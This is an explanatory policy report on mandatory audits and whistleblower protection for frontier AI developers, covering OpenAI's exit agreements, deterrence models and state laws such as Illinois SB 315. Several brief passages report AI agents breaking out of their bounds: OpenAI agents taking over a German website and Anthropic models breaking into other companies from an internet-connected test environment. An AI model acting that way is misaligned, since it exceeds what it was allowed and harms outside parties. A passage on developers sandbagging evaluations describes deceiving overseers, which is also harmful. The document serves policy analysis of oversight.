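# Mandatory Audits and Whistleblower Protection for AI Developers

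## What are AI audits and protected whistleblowing, and why are they proposed?

In an AI audit, someone outside the company examines whether an AI developer meets a stated safety standard. Whistleblowing is protected when the law shields an employee from punishment for reporting dangerous or unlawful work. Researchers and legislators often propose the two policies together to make developers of the most capable AI systems take more care. Both policies respond to the fact that people outside an AI company know far less about its systems than people inside. Illinois now mandates audits, and some US states protect whistleblowers in at least part of the AI workforce.

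### The information gap

An AI developer knows what its unreleased models can do, which safety tests its staff skipped for lack of time, and whose warnings a manager overruled. Regulators, customers and the public see only the released product and whatever the company chooses to publish about it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, concludes that the leading laboratories have the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks. It cites a 2024 transparency index in which major developers averaged 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about the measures they take against them.

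Those scores concern models the public could try, but much of what matters now happens before release. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. The report rests on more than two dozen unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot check what they say about the difficulty of controlling the models. The claim about the models' power has firmer support, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company's own staff use such models, and a thief could steal one.

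Outsiders have also learned about incidents late. In the spring of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. The public learned of it in September, when outside researchers published their findings, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). Accounts differ on how long the company had known. According to the headline of Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026), the incident stayed secret for weeks, while *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) says OpenAI reportedly knew for months. OpenAI has since alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents, and it concedes that it needs clearer standards for disclosure. Until a law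 sets such standards, the company decides when to disclose an incident.

### The basic terms, and an example

The US state laws on this subject apply to a *frontier developer*, a company that trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has over $500 million in annual revenue. Computing power is a rough measure of danger, and some researchers would use a different criterion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, because they consider capabilities more directly related to risk.

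*Due diligence* is the investigation a careful developer would do, and the precautions it would take, before training, using or releasing a risky system. A developer sets out much of what it plans to do in its *frontier AI framework*, a document that states how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in certain listed ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. Companies first wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but the state laws now require them to follow what they wrote.

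An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A *third-party audit* is broader. An outside party examines whether the developer meets a stated standard and reports its conclusion. The auditor may read records, interview staff and inspect security, and may use evaluations as part of the evidence. A *procedural audit* checks whether the developer followed the required processes, including those in its own framework, while a *substantive audit* checks whether its models and their safeguards are adequately safe. A company with a weak framework can pass a procedural audit and fail a substantive one.

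A *protected disclosure* is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making. Such punishment, called *retaliation*, includes dismissal, demotion, threats, and the loss of pay or shares. Bommasani and colleagues explain that protection tends to depend on whether the law covers the subject of the report and recognises its recipient, such as a government office or the company's board.

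Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each model before release to see whether it can help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and to withhold any model that scores above a set limit. The company then releases a new model and announces that it passed the test.

An outside laboratory might test a model and find that, after some persistence, it gives usable instructions. That result describes the model but doesn't show whether the company did what it promised. An auditor who asks for the test records might discover that the staff tested an earlier version, which the company then trained for three more weeks. This finding is about the company's conduct, and it would hold even if the final model turned out to be harmless. An engineer might then report to the state that the first run of the test gave an alarming score, that a manager had the team repeat it with fewer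 attempts per question until the score fell below the limit, and that nobody recorded the first run. The laboratory could not have found this by questioning the model, and the auditor would have found it only by luck.

The engineer may be wrong. Laboratories often repeat faulty tests, and a routine correction can look like a cover-up to an employee who sees only part of the work. But an auditor who has heard the allegation knows to search the computer logs for the missing run and ask why the team discarded it. Audits and whistleblower protection therefore achieve more together than either does alone, at least where the employee's report reaches someone with the power to check it.

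### OpenAI's exit agreements

Whistleblowing in AI became a public issue through a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper described in Vox the agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees. According to her account, as quoted by Futurism, it barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their *vested equity*, the stake in the company they had already earned as pay. For many, this stake was most likely worth millions of dollars.

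A non-disparagement clause goes further than a duty of confidentiality, which stops a former employee from publishing trade secrets. It also stops the employee from calling the company careless, even based on public facts. Because this agreement was itself secret, a listener could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, had resigned because he was losing confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work). He refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

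OpenAI retreated within days of the first report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. Documents then leaked to Vox showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity provisions, Gizmodo reported. The signatures do not prove that the executives read every clause, but they do show that the terms reached the company's leadership. OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. Quartz reported that OpenAI also told CNBC it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, except where the obligation was mutual.

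Kokotajlo risked losing the money, though the company says nobody ever did. The clause could still do harm, because people who believe such a threat keep quiet even if the company never carries it out. Press coverage that began with a leak led the company to remove the clause. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, note that the law had offered Kokotajlo little help.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

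On June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after the memo, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). It argued that AI companies have substantial private information about the capabilities of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with the public, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. It also argued that as long as this is the case, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements prevent them from doing so.

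Time counted eleven signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously, as did two who had left. The only current employee of any company to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed the letter.

It asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

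1. They would neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and would not punish such criticism by blocking vested pay.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may voice concerns about risk to the same bodies and to the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
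4. They would not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth goes furthest, since it would let employees release company secrets if they judged that the proper channels had failed. The signatories accepted, however, that employees should never release confidential material unnecessarily, and that they should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists.

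All four of the letter's requests were for voluntary commitments from companies, which can withdraw them. The letter's lasting contribution to the legal debate was to explain that existing law did not help, because ordinary whistleblower protections centre on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. An engineer who learned in 2024 that a company had released a model without running the tests in its own safety policy might have had nothing unlawful to report. Bommasani and colleagues give a nearly identical example and suggest that legislators consider covering a broader range of conduct.

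The patchwork of American whistleblower law made the problem worse. No single federal statute protects all whistleblowers, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. One federal law covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even when no law has been broken, but it applies only to government employees. Private-sector workers depend on statutes that cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and on state laws that mostly protect only reports of legal violations.

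Legally requiring developers to follow their own frameworks partly closes this gap. Skipping a promised test then becomes illegal, and an employee who reports it is reporting a legal violation, a more familiar kind of whistleblowing. The requirement doesn't cover dangers that the framework never mentions.

### Why public reporting is not enough

Most proposals for audits and whistleblower protection keep public reporting and add to it, because published reports have two weaknesses that better drafting cannot fix. First, some important information is unsafe to publish. A full account of how a model might assist a biological attack would help an attacker, and a detailed description of a company's defences would help a thief. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers already withhold such details for this reason, often rightly, and that much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. An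 auditor can read the material in private and publish a conclusion. Second, a report's reliability depends on the honesty of the company that writes it. Bommasani and colleagues recall that ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with considerable accuracy while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. The comparison matters even if AI developers are honest, because readers of a safety report cannot tell whether it leaves out a bad result.

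Audits reduce the need to rely on a company's honesty but do not eliminate it. Brundage and colleagues grade audits into four levels by how much confidence they justify. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and they judge that level not yet feasible. Some of them work at organisations that assess AI developers, such as METR, and so have a professional interest in audits, although this finding identifies a limit of the practice. For now, an employee who knows what the company kept from the auditor is one of the few safeguards against deliberate deception.

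Developers could arrange all this voluntarily, and to some extent they have. In September 2026 OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Two days later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, the three reply that they do not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond the mandates of their jobs. They also urge the company not to use their dismissal as a reason to narrow outside evaluators' access. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the episode shows that under a voluntary regime a company shares only what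 it wants. They write as advocates for whistleblowers, and what the three researchers shared, and with whom, is still not public. But the argument for compulsion does not depend on who was right, because OpenAI wrote the rules on what its staff could tell outside evaluators, decided that the three had broken them, and could narrow the evaluators' access whenever it liked.

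## How are they meant to make developers more careful?

The simplest theory treats a developer as a business that compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss from getting caught without it. Skipping a safety test saves time and money immediately, but hurts the developer only if somebody finds out. Audits and whistleblower protection both make discovery more likely.

### The deterrence calculation

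Let *c* be the cost of a precaution, including the revenue the developer loses by releasing its model later. Let *p* be the probability that someone discovers that the developer skipped it, *F* the fine, and *L* the developer's other losses on discovery, such as lost customers, lawsuits and dearer insurance. A developer that cares only about money takes the precaution when

*p*(*F* + *L*) ≥ *c*.

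*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that, for companies that hold personal data, a regulator gains more by raising the chance of detection than by raising the fine.

For example, suppose safety tests cost $5 million and the fine for skipping them is $1 million. If the chance of discovery is 0.1, the fine and the other losses must total at least $50 million, so *L* must be at least $49 million. If the chance is 0.5, an *L* of $9 million is enough. The fine makes little difference in either case. At the lower chance, doubling it to $2 million lowers the required *L* to $48 million, while raising *p* from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers it to about $44.5 million. Because the fine is smaller than the cost of the tests, it could not deter the developer by itself even if discovery were certain.

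Now suppose an audit catches the omission with probability 0.3 and an employee reports it with probability 0.2. If these events are independent, the omission escapes both with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so *p* is 0.44 and *L* must be about $10.4 million.

| How the omission comes to light | *p* | Smallest *L* that deters |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's report only | 0.20 | $24.0 million |
| Audit only | 0.30 | $15.7 million |
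| Both, independently | 0.44 | $10.4 million |
| Both, but employees report only what the audit finds anyway | 0.30 | $15.7 million |
| Both, but employees report only what the audit misses | 0.50 | $9.0 million |

Assuming independence simplifies the arithmetic but is unrealistic. A manager who hides an omission well hides it from both the auditor and most of the staff, which pushes the result towards the fourth row. But if a company needs ten people to falsify its records, each of them is a witness, which pushes the result towards the fifth row.

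The formula leaves out a developer's own reasons to avoid an accident, which will lead it to take some precautions even when *p* is zero. It also leaves out the delay before a penalty, which can make a developer less careful. A company that expects to win or lose its market within a year may care little about a penalty that arrives in three years.

A state could raise the fine instead of paying for more detection. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) recalls the economist Gary Becker's argument that a very large fine with few inspections deters as well as a small fine with many, and costs less. In the example, if the fine were the only deterrent, it would have to be $50 million at *p* = 0.1. The state AI laws cap their fines, but audits and whistleblower protection can still raise the chance of discovery.

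An audit's chance of catching a fault depends on how well the auditor looks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32% a year, and about 69% over three annual audits. Better tools, or a better choice of which eight controls to inspect, raise both numbers. The three-year figure assumes that the audits are independent, but an auditor who uses the same method each year may well miss the same fault again. Finding a fault in the third year is also rather late if the model went on sale in the first.

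### Inspection games

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but in practice an inspector decides whether to look, and the developer tries to guess the decision. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) sets out the standard model, an *inspection game*, in which one player chooses whether to break a rule and the other chooses whether to inspect. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, nobody breaks the rule and the inspections are wasted effort, but once the inspections stop, breaking the rule becomes worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning, both players choose at random with specific probabilities, so some violations continue.

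In this model, a heavier fine reduces the number of inspections but does not change how often the developer cheats. The developer must cheat just often enough to leave the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, and that rate depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards. The inspector must inspect just often enough to leave the developer indifferent between complying and cheating, and a heavier fine lowers that rate. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this result by its usual name, the "paradox of penalties", and summarises the laboratory experiments on it. These seem to support about half of the theory. Higher punishment did reduce inspection, as expected, but offenders responded to the penalty more than the theory predicts.

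A compulsory annual audit avoids part of the problem, since the inspector cannot choose to skip it. *Audit Games* (2013), which uses the example of a hospital checking on its employees, shows that an inspector who commits to an audit policy does better than one who decides case by case, even though the employees know the policy. Illinois will make such a commitment when its annual audits begin in 2028. But the law can set the frequency of audits more easily than their thoroughness.

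*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models that second problem in an AI race. Companies compete for a large prize, and one that neglects safety develops faster but risks a disaster. Each company must hire a private regulator, which may or may not have paid for good detection tools. In the main simulations, a well-equipped regulator exposes an unsafe company 60% of the time and a badly equipped one never does. Companies know which kind of regulator they have before they decide how safe to be. If the regulator catches an unsafe company, that company must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Over time, companies and regulators copy whichever of their peers earn most.

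In a model by Bova and colleagues, whether developers become more careful depends on how the government pays the regulators. If it pays a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, companies behave well in front of a well-equipped regulator. That regulator then collects nothing and gives up its expensive tools, and the companies go back to cutting corners. The results are better when the government pays every regulator a flat sum and takes it back from any that missed a violation. If the sum covers the extra cost of good tools, many regulators buy them and more companies develop safely. However, a detection rate well above 60% pushes companies into precautions that do society more harm than good.

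The simulations use fifty companies that learn by imitation, whereas real frontier developers are few and plan ahead. The remedy also assumes that the government can find out what a regulator missed. An employee could report this to the government, but the model doesn't include employees.

### Courts, insurers and colleagues

Much of *L* comes from people other than the regulator. A developer that promises a test in its published framework and then skips it may have broken both the duty to follow the framework and any ban on misleading statements about safety. Audits make the misleading statement easier to prove, because auditors spend much of their time comparing claims with records. Investors and customers who relied on the claim may also sue. A developer can avoid making false statements by promising less, since a promise to test "where appropriate" is almost impossible to break. It can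 also withhold information. *How Enforcement Affects Disclosure* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a model of corporate reporting in which some firms do this illegally because enforcement is too weak to deter them.

After harm has occurred, a court deciding a negligence case asks whether the developer took the care that a reasonable developer would have taken, but AI is so new that there is little settled practice to compare it with. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proposes letting courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its peers. A company that fell behind the better practice in its industry would then take on legal risk, and each improvement by one developer would put some pressure on the rest. A clean audit could also serve as a defence in court, which would reward careful developers but also those that found a lenient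 auditor.

Insurers and investors can act earlier. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that insurers have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic AI risk, which makes it hard for an insurance market to form. (Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification.) With audit reports, an insurer could charge more to developers with poor evidence of safety. A developer would pay the higher premium whether or not anyone discovered a particular omission, which gives it a stronger reason to be careful. But insurers price only the losses they would have to pay, and the worst AI accidents could far exceed the limit of any policy, so premiums would not reflect the full risk.

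The last of these pressures comes from inside the company. A safety manager who wants to delay a release usually has to argue that something might go wrong, while the sales team knows what the delay will cost. If an audit is coming, the manager can add that the auditor will ask for the test results. Brundage and colleagues also propose giving the board the full, unredacted report, so that a warning could reach the directors even if an executive had overruled it. This effect is plausible but very hard to measure, because companies seldom record the shortcuts they decided not to take.

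### Assurance about rivals

The cost of a precaution depends partly on competitors. Three months of extra testing is manageable if every developer does it but may be ruinous if one doesn't. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' choices in a short race game depended on their opponents' behaviour and on whether they were ahead or behind, although this came from exploratory analysis. Credible audits of all developers could lower *c* for each of them by showing that the others were doing the same work.

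Two economic models examine how much firms must know about each other before they will hold back. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance their technology until they decide to stop for good. The risk of disaster grows as the leader advances, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the danger outweighs the gain from a further lead, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If firms learn slowly enough that a rival has stopped, racing on until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium.

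In the second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can speed up, slow down or pause while safety research catches up at a steady rate. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. An audit that covered unreleased AI models would shorten the time a firm could hide its capabilities, provided its rivals learned the audit's conclusion.

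More information does not always help in these models. *Racing to Ruin* finds that when firms are only moderately confident that their rival is rational, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has found a dangerous capability in its own system. A public warning helps defenders, but it also suggests that the laboratory has made progress, and a rival may speed up in response. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often. In Ding's numerical illustration, 18% of advanced laboratories with such a finding publish it, compared with 28% of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Adding a confidential channel to defenders alongside public warnings raises the shares that report to 31% and 33%, and the rival then speeds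 up after only 8% of public warnings. These percentages depend on numbers that Ding chose, so they illustrate a mechanism and do not predict what real companies would do. Still, the model gives a reason to let rivals know that a developer has kept its commitments without revealing what its tests found.

### What auditors see and what employees know

An auditor can demand records from across the company but relies largely on what the company hands over, while an employee may know that a document is missing. In at least 90% of the cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), the whistleblower worked for the organisation responsible for the wrongdoing. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that whistleblowing has proved particularly effective where outsiders lack information, as they do in AI.

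The table above combines the two chances of discovery, but each policy can also make the other work better. Deceiving an auditor usually takes several people, and legal protection makes each of them more likely to expose the deception, so auditors receive more accurate information even if nobody ever reports anything. Audits also give employees something definite to report. An official can check a claim that the company gave the auditor an edited log, but not an opinion that the company is moving too fast. Employees can also report that an auditor didn't look, which is the information that the flat-payment scheme of Bova and colleagues requires.

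A determined company can weaken both audits and whistleblower protection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) doubts that rewards for whistleblowers would overcome a major effort to divide information among staff and cultivate their loyalty. If only four people know that a test failed, and all four own a great deal of company stock, they may tell neither the auditor nor the whistleblower hotline.

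An employee also can't report what nobody in the company has noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models at other companies. A contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access, and nobody noticed for months. According to Freedman and Hadfield, Anthropic discovered the break-ins only when it reviewed its records in response to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. An auditor who asked how the company monitored its test environments might have found the weakness, and perhaps the break-ins.

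### The incentive not to find out

Both policies punish a developer for what others can show it knew or did. A developer can respond by being more careful or by avoiding knowledge that others could use against it.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the classic analysis. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a test costs $2 million and has a 50% chance of a good result. A good result would bring in $10 million of extra profit, and a bad one would lose the company $8 million if customers heard of it. A company that may keep a bad result to itself expects to gain $3 million ($5 million minus the $2 million cost), so it runs the test. A company that must publish either result expects to lose $1 million ($5 million minus $4 million minus $2 million), so it doesn't. (This calculation ignores customers' suspicion of companies that stay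 silent. Polinsky and Shavell include that suspicion, which narrows the gap without closing it.) Mandatory disclosure gives the public more of what companies know but also leads companies to know less, and either effect can be larger.

Polinsky and Shavell find the same problem under negligence law. In their model, it disappears under strict liability, where a company pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. Customers who expect full compensation don't need to know the test result. That solution is less useful for catastrophic risks, since a developer might be unable to pay for the damage and most of the victims might never have been its customers.

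Stronger enforcement does not solve the problem either. Dahm and colleagues treat legal protection for whistleblowers as one of the factors that determine the chance of detection. In their model, stricter monitoring leads companies to conceal fewer bad results but also discourages testing. They also find that the public becomes more confident in a product when an inspection finds nothing, and that a more thorough inspection raises confidence further. This effect applies directly to audits, and it also benefits companies that have successfully hidden a problem or never looked for one.

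A developer that does run its tests can still avoid leaving evidence. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice that warns companies about engineers who describe a possible design fault in an email, because an opposing lawyer may later show the email to a jury. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a case that Ford lost partly because of its own internal documents about a risk. A cautious executive learns to discuss such things in person, which leaves no written record for the auditor or for a colleague who joins the project six months later and needs to know about the fault.

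A company can also route the discussion through its lawyers. *Legal privilege* keeps communications between a client and its lawyer confidential when their purpose is legal advice. If the lawyers commission an inquiry into a failed safeguard, the company may claim that the report is privileged. The law firm Cooley warns that the audits required in Illinois may produce "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence for lawsuits, and it is already giving developers the ordinary legal advice to review the role of privilege in the audit process.

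### Making ignorance costly

The most direct remedy is to require the test itself. Polinsky and Shavell note that if the government could perfectly regulate what companies investigate, compulsory disclosure would no longer discourage investigation. Regulators know too little to do this perfectly. US rules, for example, made bicycle manufacturers test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and made mattress manufacturers test for fire resistance but not for poisonous smoke. AI tests are even easier to evade. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a developer could do badly on purpose by putting little effort into drawing out a dangerous capability, giving outside testers a weaker version of the model, or leaving out the relevant tests and results. A useful rule must therefore specify how much effort the developer makes and which version of the model it tests,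 and the auditor must check both.

Record-keeping duties are meant to keep safety concerns from going unwritten. Casper and colleagues argue that companies will tend to suppress documents about danger unless the law requires them and lets outsiders examine them. Under such a law, sparse records make a company look careless. The penalty for a missing record should be at least as large as the penalty for the worst thing it could have shown, or companies will still have an incentive to destroy it. Automatic logs help because nobody has to decide whether to write them. Ding suggests that an oversight body or outside evaluator hold confidential logs of all evaluations, which would reveal whether a developer publishes only some of its findings.

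Some knowledge will go unrecorded whatever the law requires. Auditors can recover part of it by interviewing staff, which Brundage and colleagues include in the access an auditor should have. Whistleblower protection can also help recover it if it covers what employees saw and heard as well as what they can document. A statute can require developers to keep test results and incident logs as ordinary records open to the auditor, while letting them keep legal advice about those records private.

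Lawmakers can also reward companies for looking for risks. Pharma Manufacturing's *Drug safety information and the "transparency paradox"* describes a proposal by the scholar Cahoy to give drug companies some protection from liability if they seek out new information about risks. Cahoy does not propose complete immunity, because a company that faces no liability gains nothing by looking further than the rules require. Dana's *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution* considers the same idea for nanotechnology. A similar arrangement for AI might reduce the penalty for a danger that the developer found and promptly reported, but keep the full penalty for one that an auditor or employee had to expose.

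Dahm and colleagues conclude that the best fine for concealment may be well below the highest possible one, because a very high fine discourages companies from testing. This argument is weaker where the law requires the test, because a developer that skips it to stay ignorant commits a violation that an auditor can find.

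## What do the laws require auditors to check?

Illinois is the only US state that requires annual outside audits of frontier developers. Its auditors will mainly check whether each company followed the framework it wrote for itself. California and New York considered similar audits but dropped them. In the European Union, a voluntary code calls for outside tests of individual models. Under a bill in the US Congress, licensed experts would judge whether the largest developers' precautions are good enough.

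### How the requirement reached Illinois

California has twice come close to passing an audit law. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2026. An earlier plan, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* analysis, gave them until 2028. The bill would also have banned releasing any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Auditors would have checked compliance with that ban, so they would have had to form some view of how dangerous the model was.

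Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. The California Legislature's *SB 53* floor analysis (2025) quotes a passage from his veto message objecting that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. The passage does not mention audits.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied on transparency. In July 2025 an Assembly committee added annual audits of whether each large developer followed its own safety protocol. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported the explanation of the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, that companies "will be defining their own safety protocols" and will then have to follow them. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the committee's *SB 53* analysis of July 2025.

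By early September the bill no longer required audits. The committee's *SB 53* analysis of September 2025 says legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The analysis also lists a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and a rise in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, so dropping the audits looks like one of several concessions. It is hard to establish who objected to the audits in particular. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained to legislators about vague definitions, heavy paperwork and the exposure of business secrets, but audits are not among its objections in the floor analysis.

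Wiener's communications director told San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics (*California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*). When the newspaper asked who had wanted which edits and why, a spokesperson said the office was "unable to answer". At a September hearing, Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, similarly attributed the last round of amendments to negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025).

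Deleting the audit requirement made the law depend more on employees. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that, without audits, catching a company that broke its promises would depend almost entirely on someone inside speaking up. Yet legislators also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protection, so fewer people could safely do so.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also lost its audit requirement. According to the 2025 memo *AI Audits*, draft A6453-A required an annual third-party audit, a review of internal controls and a certificate signed by the lead auditor, but the next draft, A6453-B, had none of these. The memo suggests that legislators in both states dropped audits to help their bills pass, but this is an inference. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights,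 says instead that New York first passed the requirement and then "quietly stripped" it after months of negotiations under heavy industry influence. The memo is more precise about the drafts. Neither source cites an official reason for the change, and New York's legislators do not seem to have given one publicly.

Illinois kept the audits in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The House had passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. OpenAI still preferred a federal law, but one of its representatives told a Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could lead by adopting aligned rules. The main objection to the audits came from TechNet, a coalition of technology executives.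 Its representative argued that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications.

The support of two leading developers may explain why Illinois kept its audit requirement, although Anthropic had also supported SB 53 in California. Illinois's law requires the same review of internal controls and signed certificate as New York's abandoned draft. Its audits begin two years earlier than California's would have.

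(Dougherty also writes that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under its law. Cooley disagrees and finds no audit requirement in either New York's law or California's, which fits the memo's account of the drafts.)

In September 2026 Newsom signed two California bills on outside assessment, as MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reported. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 establishes how independent verification organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. California does not yet require frontier developers to use auditors, and the registry does not appear to change that. The rules in the 2025 version of AB 1405 apply to audits that another state statute requires, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's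 *AB 1405* analysis.

### What the Illinois audit covers

Section 10(d) of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. This will affect very few companies. California's law uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and in 2025 the San Francisco Public Press counted five companies above them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

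Most of the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duty to publish and follow a framework and the duty to hire an auditor both begin a year later. The first auditors will therefore have little conduct under the Illinois framework to examine unless they wait. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports could appear well after the start of 2028.

The auditor checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section". Cooley describes this as an audit of compliance with the whole Act, but the words refer only to section 10. That section requires a large developer to:

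- publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year;
- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, including a summary of its risk assessments;
- send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

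The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state is in section 15, and whistleblower protection is also in a separate section. A developer that learns of a critical safety incident and doesn't tell the state within the required 72 hours has broken the law, but the auditor has no explicit duty to look for that violation. The auditor might still find it indirectly, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to such incidents. If the company promised in its framework to report them on time, a late report would also violate the framework.

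Section 17 of the Illinois Act makes this reading a little less certain. It allows a developer to comply with an equivalent federal law instead, but only if that law requires audits of "critical safety incident reporting" as well as of risk assessments. Legislators may have assumed that their own audits covered incident reports, though they did not write that into section 10(d).

### Who performs the audit, and what the auditor receives

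The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and show competence for the work. That competence includes experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has hired such experts could qualify even if its lead auditor has never tested a model. The Act creates no licence or examination for auditors. TechNet's objection has some merit here, because AI safety auditors lack the generally accepted standards that financial auditors have developed over decades of practice.

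A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, so it cannot hire a firm in which it owns shares. It may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result, so it cannot offer a bonus for a clean report. But the Act does not define "financial interest", and it lets the developer choose its auditor.

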